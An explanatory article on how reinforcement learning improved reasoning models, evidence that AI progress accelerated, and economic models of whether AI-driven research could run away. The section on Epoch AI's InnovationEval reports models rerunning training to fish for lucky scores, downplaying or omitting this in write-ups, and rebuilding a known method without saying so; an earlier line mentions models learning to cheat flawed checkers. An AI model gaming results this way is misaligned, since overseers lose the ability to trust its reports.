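OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between 2023 and the end of 2025, but its models became far better at tasks that take many steps. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, and in 2025 GPT-5 solved about 95% of that year's problems. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that turns a pretrained model into a reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Reinforcement learning needs a capable pretrained model, so it adds to pretraining rather than replacing it.

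### Training on tasks a computer can mark

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training program makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. People couldn't mark millions of attempts, so developers began with tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer and programs that must pass a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure:

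1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. In each attempt, it writes up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then a solution.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
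5. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become slightly more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage slightly less.
6. The adjusted model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If only one is right, its advantage is +0.94. If all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Useful problems are therefore hard ones that the model can sometimes solve, and they stop being useful as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

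Developers thus need a steady supply of new tasks with reliable marking. Anthropic has thousands of such training environments, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model learns to cheat if the checker accepts cheating, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

A model can learn to reason without worked examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had trained to reason using rewards alone. During training, its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Khatri and colleagues put the training at 100,000 processor-hours, 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

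### Paying for accuracy with time

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, it does about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as it would if it answered immediately, and it can build on the intermediate results it has written down.

Ordinary models gain little from writing longer answers. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the extra length to break a problem into parts or go back to find a mistake. Toby Ord compared the charts that AI companies publish and found that 100 times as much reasoning often raises accuracy on a hard test from about 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

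The developer pays for training once, but pays for longer reasoning every time the model answers a question. An answer that cost one cent would cost a dollar if it used 100 times as much text. In one early case Ord examined, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much text as the model it came from. Most of its improvement came from that extra length, and it was only somewhat better when the two models wrote the same amount.

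### Models with the same loss

Comparing models with nearly equal pretraining loss shows how much the later stages of training add. Kaplan compared several such models in his December reply to Pachocki, and oaoage lists the figures. Kaplan used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores, which differ by two points or less.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index |
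|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

From GPT-4o to o3, Anthropic's index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly by scaling up pretraining, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Discussing Pachocki's proposed limits, Kaplan concludes that a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, 凤凰网 reports.

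Reinforcement learning on reasoning may not account for all of these gains. Three of the ten points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet came with the October 2024 version, which wasn't a reasoning model. Developers also improve the example answers they train on and the instructions they give, which doesn't necessarily affect pretraining loss. Still, 22 points is a lot. On the public index, the best models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year. At that pace, the 18 points between GPT-4o and o3 would have taken three years instead of 11 months.

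### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examined whether reasoning models had changed the pace of progress as a whole. The researchers used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. They fitted eight curves to each:

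| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models follow one line and other models follow another |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace changes once, on whatever date fits best, or not at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
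| Power law | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | The score becomes infinite on a particular date |

A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, compared its predictions with later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The main comparison covered forecasts up to six months ahead. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or using the main numbered releases of three companies. One version filled in the days between records, because companies that release models more often can otherwise seem to progress faster. The overall conclusions held for all four.

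Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on three of the measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecast, and there was no sign that progress had sped up.

Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. Its study is good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence on whether it sped up once or is still speeding up. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of data on information technology.

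The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming. Developers targeted those subjects, and a computer can mark the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Progress in writing, legal judgement or management may not have sped up. WeirdML complicates this explanation, because it is also a programming test. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions matter, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained them for that. If so, the speed-up doesn't extend to all of programming. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

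The dates don't fit well either. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the change in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It estimated that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before the change and about 15 afterward. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, but not until October.

Models without reasoning also seem to have sped up. In Epoch AI's scores, the best of them gained 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then 10 more by February 2025. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was so far ahead in 2023 that its rivals needed a year to catch up, which made the leading score look flat. Another is that developers were already using reinforcement learning, and text written by reasoning models, to improve their ordinary models. The size of the first gain is also uncertain, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs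 from 121 to 130. Reasoning models probably caused much of the acceleration, but dividing models into these two groups overstates how much.

### One break at each company

In November 2026, nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of that year and took the lead, so they set the pace for the whole industry. Anthropic's models improved at an unchanged rate in 2024, then about twice as fast from late 2025. Each company's progress followed a roughly straight line before it sped up and a steeper one afterwards.

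Epoch AI's public scores fit this account of Anthropic fairly well. The top score among Anthropic's models rose about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026, though the second figure depends on only a few models.

As nostalgebraist points out, no company has doubled its pace twice, so two doublings in two years may not mean a fourfold speed-up with perhaps more to come. Two companies may each have adopted the same technique at different times. If so, each sped up only once, and another speed-up would require another technique.

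This matters for a dispute about the cause of Anthropic's recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic then redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding, which was that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't be large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving at Anthropic a year later than at OpenAI. OpenAI's progress sped up similarly in 2024, when AI agents were still poor at research, and nobody credited AI assistance.

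The weakness of that alternative is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its break, so the explanation works only if Anthropic used the technique on a large scale later. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) offers a third reading in *dprkay's Shortform*, which redraws METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the points well.

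More data may help show which explanation is right. If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve, whereas if Anthropic adopted a technique late, its line should stay straight. There is less than a year of data since the break, so either explanation is still possible.

### The curve of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a measured S-curve of its own. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours to find out how accuracy rises with training compute, and fitted this formula:

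R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that are correct after training with compute C. R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of compute in place of time. The table shows a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a B of 2.

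| Compute as a multiple of M | Correct | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 22.4% | |
| ½ | 28.0% | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 40.0% | 12 points |
| 2 | 52.0% | 12 points |
| 4 | 57.6% | 5.6 points |

The largest test was a run of 100,000 processor-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. For the researchers' best combination of methods, the fitted curve levels off at 61% on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training.

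Many changes, such as a better order of problems, mostly helped the model approach its ceiling sooner, but others raised the ceiling. The software that writes the attempts and the software that adjusts the model round their numbers differently, and the small mismatches disturb training. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, though it made little difference to the small model once the other improvements were in place. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did using larger batches of attempts.

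Progress in pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger pretrained model, had a far higher ceiling than the small model and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The 61% ceiling therefore applies to one model, trained repeatedly on the same 53,000 or so problems with one set of methods, and not to reinforcement learning in general. Still, it shows that a developer who only adds compute will run into diminishing returns, and that the methods that look best in a short run can do worse than others in a long one.

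Later work casts some doubt on the S-shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) compared the formula with a simpler one that has no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly, because the plateau usually appears only at far more compute than most researchers can afford. Someone with only the three middle rows of the table above would see 28, 40 and 52% and draw a straight line. In mathematics, forecasts with either formula were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but they were less reliable in programming and planning. Researchers therefore cannot use such a curve to predict a distant ceiling.

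### Ord's argument about cost

In October 2025 Ord argued that reinforcement learning was near the end of the gains it could make with little compute, whether or not it had a ceiling. His evidence came mainly from charts that OpenAI had published with its reasoning models. On AIME, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's accuracy from about 33% to 66%. Letting it reason for 100 times as long raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. By that comparison, ten times as much training raises accuracy only about as much as three times as much reasoning.

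Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. He estimated that an equal improvement would take 1,000 times as much reasoning or a million times as much reinforcement learning. He thinks reinforcement learning needs so much more because the model learns so little from each attempt. Pretraining supplies a correct answer for every token, while in reinforcement learning a model may write 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

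Reinforcement learning was still a bargain when companies made the shift from pretraining that Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes, because they had spent so little on it. Ord's reasoning is easiest to follow with total training compute, counting pretraining as 1:

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Total compute | Increase over the row above |
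|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the project's total cost, while the last multiplies it by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies weren't far behind.

A company with enough users might still pay for the last step. Ten times as much training would let the model reach the same accuracy with a third of the reasoning, which saves two-thirds of the compute used to answer questions. The step adds 9 units of training compute, so it reduces total compute only if answering users' questions would otherwise take more than 13.5 units. That is nearly seven times the training compute in the third row, but a popular model could use that much.

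The weakest part of Ord's argument is the assumption that the exchange rates stay fixed. They come from one company's methods in 2024 and 2025 and from charts without numbers on the compute axis. Khatri and colleagues show that better methods and larger pretrained models change how much each hour of training achieves. Anthropic's modest training runs in 2026 also suggest that raw compute isn't the only way to make progress.

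Overall progress hasn't slowed since Ord wrote. The leading ECI score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months before GPT-5 and by 12.5 in the ten months after it, according to Epoch AI. METR's Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. But this doesn't refute Ord's claim about reinforcement learning, because pretraining started to improve again in 2026 and could have made up for a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

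### Why loss and capability disagree

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change. METR's tentative explanation is that scores also depend on how well models use long written reasoning. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that makes better use of extra output tokens can score higher even if its loss stays the same. The explanation comes from a 5 December research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. According to Techkoll, METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

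If that is right, longer reasoning must be contributing less than it did, because pretraining is contributing more and the overall trend has not sped up. Earlier models allow a rough estimate of pretraining's contribution. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by about 7 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026 would add about 14 points a year, which equals the index's total yearly gain since reasoning models appeared. Using GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 instead gives nearly 50 points a year.

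Those figures are the best available hint that reinforcement learning improved OpenAI's models less in 2026 than in the two years before, but they can't be taken literally. The relationship between loss and index points has clearly not been constant, and the index may understate the newest models if its hardest tests are too easy for them. Evaluators could check whether the gains from reinforcement learning shrank by giving old and new models the same limited number of output tokens. If the gains did shrink, OpenAI's scores under that limit should start to climb faster in early 2026, as expected from its loss figures.

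## What new techniques cost, and whether AI can find them faster

Reinforcement learning was ready when OpenAI's pretraining stalled, but AI companies were also spending more on research every year. If each new technique takes more research to find than the last, progress will slow unless research keeps growing. Economists have measured how much research had to grow in other industries to keep progress steady. AI companies now hope that AI will do the extra research, and in 2026 outsiders began to test whether it can.

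### Eighteen times the research for each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided technological growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is the percentage improvement that one unit of effort yields. To measure effort, the four economists divided spending on research by the average pay of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so a pay rise doesn't count as more effort.

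Their best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 35% a year compounded continuously. Over the same period, research effort at chipmakers and their suppliers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Strained silicon, high-k insulators and FinFETs all arrived during this period, so the 18-fold rise includes the effort of finding successor techniques.

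Total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by changes in labour and capital, is the measure of technology for the US economy as a whole. It now grows more slowly than it did in the 1930s, even though research effort has risen 23-fold since then. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year, halving every 13 years. At that rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

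National figures alone could mislead. If researchers spread out over more products, the total effort could grow while the effort behind each product stayed the same. The economists therefore also studied single products, such as crops and medicines, and individual firms, and found falling research productivity there too. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States and found the same decline.

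The result depends on measuring progress in percentages, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether steady percentage growth is the right benchmark. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so the number of transistors added per researcher ended up some 160,000 times higher than in 1971. Both calculations are correct, but percentages are better for judging whether progress is accelerating.

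The data are also imperfect. Chip companies' research budgets also paid for faster and cheaper designs, so the effort spent on density may have risen by less than 18 times. Total factor productivity depends on recessions, regulation and foreign inventions as well as American research. And if effort rises because rival companies pay several teams to solve the same problem, research productivity can fall even when ideas are no harder to find.

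### The growth equation

Economists separate duplicated work from harder problems with an equation:

g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. With λ = 0.6, doubling research effort raises g by 52%. With β = 0.4, doubling the level of technology lowers g by 24%.

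Growth stays steady only if the two effects cancel, which requires R to grow β/λ times as fast as A. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, for example, research effort must grow 67% a year for technology to grow 50% a year. If λ is 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 0.2 for chip density and about 3 for the US economy. Each 1% increase in chip density made further progress only about 0.2% harder, which helps explain why Moore's law lasted so long.

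Now suppose that AI does the research and that R rises in proportion to A. This could happen if an algorithm that needs half the compute lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The equation then becomes

g = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. The table starts both cases at 50% a year, compounded continuously, with λ = 0.6.

| Year | Level if β = 0.4 | Growth rate | Level if β = 0.8 | Growth rate |
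|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 63% | 2.5 | 42% |
| 4 | 12.9 | 83% | 5.4 | 36% |
| 6 | 98 | 125% | 10.5 | 31% |
| 8 | 3,125 | 250% | 18.9 | 28% |

Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15% when β is 0.4 but lowers it by 13% when β is 0.8, even though AI does all the research and gets better at it every year. Progress is still fast in the second case, at 19-fold in eight years.

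*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, weighs the same two forces. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That would raise R, and therefore growth, in a single jump, but whether growth kept rising afterwards would still depend on λ and β.

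The accelerating case can't last, because its level becomes infinite in year 10. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this hyperbolic growth and note that frictions in finite systems typically turn it into an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows when those frictions would begin to matter for AI research.

One thing that slows progress is the time it takes to build and use each new model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls this the generation time and shows that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. By year 8 of the accelerating case, technology would be doubling about every three months. The largest training runs already take about that long, so developers would need either shorter runs or bigger gains from each run.

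### Experiments that need scarce compute

AI researchers can't tell whether most training methods work without trying them, and trials use computer time. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A company that doubles both its labour and its compute doubles its progress. If AI assistants give it ten times the labour but its compute stays the same, its progress increases only 3.5-fold.

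The split between labour and experiment compute also changes the condition for acceleration. Suppose β is 0.7. If both inputs grow in proportion to A, their exponents add up to 1, which is more than β, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23%. If only labour grows, the relevant exponent is 0.55, which is less than β, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 10%. The same AI researchers could therefore accelerate progress at a company with plenty of chips but not at one with too few.

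Better algorithms can partly relieve this shortage. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model also halves the compute needed for a small experiment. But better algorithms help less if researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the largest they can build, because those models keep growing.

Greenblatt's formula may be too optimistic, since it lets labour replace compute without limit. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a stricter case for programming, disputed by other METR researchers, in which every project needs coding and non-coding work in fixed proportion. If non-coding work took up half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law, applied to people instead of computers, implies that even infinitely fast coding could at most double their output.

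### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of AI's effect on a company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

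The main finding, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

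Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but this is a judgement based largely on evidence METR could not publish. Tadepalli's lower figure of under 50% depends partly on how one assigns credit. If AI assistants make researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli attributes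 the resulting progress to compute, but part of it might not have happened without the assistants.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. She did not work on the assessment, although she is at METR. Her estimate has four steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
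2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.
4. After several months of this, the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging their own speed.

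Most of this evidence shows faster work on known techniques. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". AI that writes code, starts experiments and finds faults can greatly speed up research whose main ideas come from people.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term refers to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

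Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no measured rate, so it is weak evidence of acceleration. In the growth equation, steady progress requires ever more research effort, so AI could supply much of that effort without progress speeding up.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can discover new techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation called InnovationEval, in which a model has to invent a method for the later stages of training. The evaluation compares the model's method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access.

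On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also made training much slower, and when compared after similar running time, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods the model could see. Fable 5's method didn't meaningfully improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. If a useless method has a one in ten chance of beating the baseline in any single run, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. A company that used such results would have to pay people to check them, which would reduce the saving.

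Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning that it had done so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble making a known idea work, not just coming up with a new one.

This test covers only one task with a small budget, and it compares the models with a human method that had succeeded well enough to publish. Most human attempts fail, so a fair comparison would include what a typical researcher achieves with 3,000 processor-hours. Epoch AI's test shows that these models can't reliably match a good human result, but it doesn't measure how far they are from an average one.

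### New ideas in mathematics

The results in mathematics are very different. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof that, with a suitable outside force, a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can become infinite in a finite time.

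One of the November results is a new technique. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. OpenAI's AI found the first strongly polynomial algorithm for it, which means the algorithm is efficient and its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts finding such an algorithm among the field's two big open problems. The new algorithm isn't necessarily faster in practice than the ones companies already use.

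These results make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat ideas from its training text, because experts had tried to solve these problems for decades. But mathematics avoids most of the difficulties in Epoch AI's test. People give the model an exact statement of what to prove, and it doesn't have to train anything to find out whether an argument holds. The proof-checking program Lean can test every step, and a wrong proof can't pass by chance. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day.

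In terms of the growth equation, mathematics needs plenty of labour and very little experiment compute. Training research needs plenty of both, and its results are noisy and may change with scale. AI should therefore find new techniques soonest where results are easy to check. Genewein and colleagues give as examples the faster ways to multiply matrices and better chip circuits that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found in 2025. AlphaEvolve also made one important operation in training Gemini models 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1% because the operation was a small part of the work.

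The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can discover new ideas, but weaker evidence that it can discover a training technique as important as pretraining or reinforcement learning. Even if a model came up with a good training idea, testing it could take months of computer time.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that the process can sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates from the available data that the feedback is only 10 to 20% as strong as it would need to be. On a simple reading, a 10% improvement in AI would then lead to a further 1 to 2%, then a few tenths of a percent, and so on, for a total of about 11 to 12.5%.

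Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI, whose models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than their programming test scores suggested they could do alone. The company's use of AI tokens per researcher also grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused all of that increase, each tenfold increase in tokens produced only about 25% more experiments.

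However, this comparison could understate the benefit. Even if the assistants don't change the number of experiments, which depends on how many chips each researcher can use, better planning or analysis could make each experiment more informative. METR's assessment is a more direct measure of what ultimately matters, which is how fast the models improve.

Naam returned to the subject in October with *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), which argues that running many copies of a model helps less than people assume. A large group of agents can solve many problems sooner, but its ability to solve harder ones grows slowly and may stop growing. This would mean a low λ in the growth equation. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

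Naam doubted that copies of the models then available could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. The proofs released since then are evidence against this in mathematics, though they may owe more to newer models than to larger numbers of agents. The Navier–Stokes proof, which many people attribute to a group of about 10,000 agents, is the better example of what many agents can do, but nobody has published a comparison with a single agent given the same total computing time.

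Later evidence also went against his claim that there was no sign of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra expects the speed-up to compound, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her colleagues' evidence also surprised other informed observers. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

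Even so, one doubling of the pace doesn't refute Naam's main argument. When a company first gives its researchers good assistants, R jumps and so does growth, whatever λ and β are. If β is larger than λ, growth then falls back unless something other than improving AI, such as more chips, keeps adding research effort. Cotra's third step relies on the same effect. We could tell that the loop sustains itself if Anthropic's pace kept rising with no faster growth in staff or experiment compute, but a year of data isn't enough to establish that.

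Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate is most useful as a guide to what to measure: how much research the extra AI labour produces, and how much that research improves the next model.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers often test which side of the threshold AI is on by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls this ratio r. On a steady path, r equals λ/β, so progress accelerates on its own if r is above 1.

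The estimate can be too high if new algorithms work best in large models, as the transformer did. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives an example with invented numbers. A method might save 10% of the compute in a small training run but make a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. If a company finds the method and then trains much larger models, it will credit the whole fourfold gain to the method. If AI improves itself while the number of chips stays about the same, training runs won't grow that much, so most of the gain won't occur.

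Davidson thinks the error is small in practice, because companies probably compare new algorithms with fairly recent ones. His invented example goes as follows:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it uses new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient.
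3. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations.
4. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, so the gain at constant scale is 2.5 times.

On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is about three-quarters of 3.3, so the correction would lower an estimated r of 1.2 to about 0.9, changing the prediction from acceleration to slowdown. An estimate of 2 would stay well above the threshold of 1. Whether Davidson's "small" effect matters depends on how close r is to 1. Comparing algorithms more often reduces the error, because compute grows less between comparisons and the older algorithms in each one already include earlier inventions.

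This addresses the worry about measurement better than the one about discovery. If compute stopped growing, the next invention like the transformer might look like a modest improvement, and researchers might drop it. Davidson wants companies to publish results at constant scale, which would show how much of their recent progress depends on growing compute. So far, outsiders can't calculate r with any confidence.

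### Chips, electricity and money

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in AI hardware by about 2.5. Algorithms become at least three times as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If investment stopped growing, the product would fall to 4.5. Progress in algorithms would probably slow too, because researchers would have fewer additional chips for experiments.

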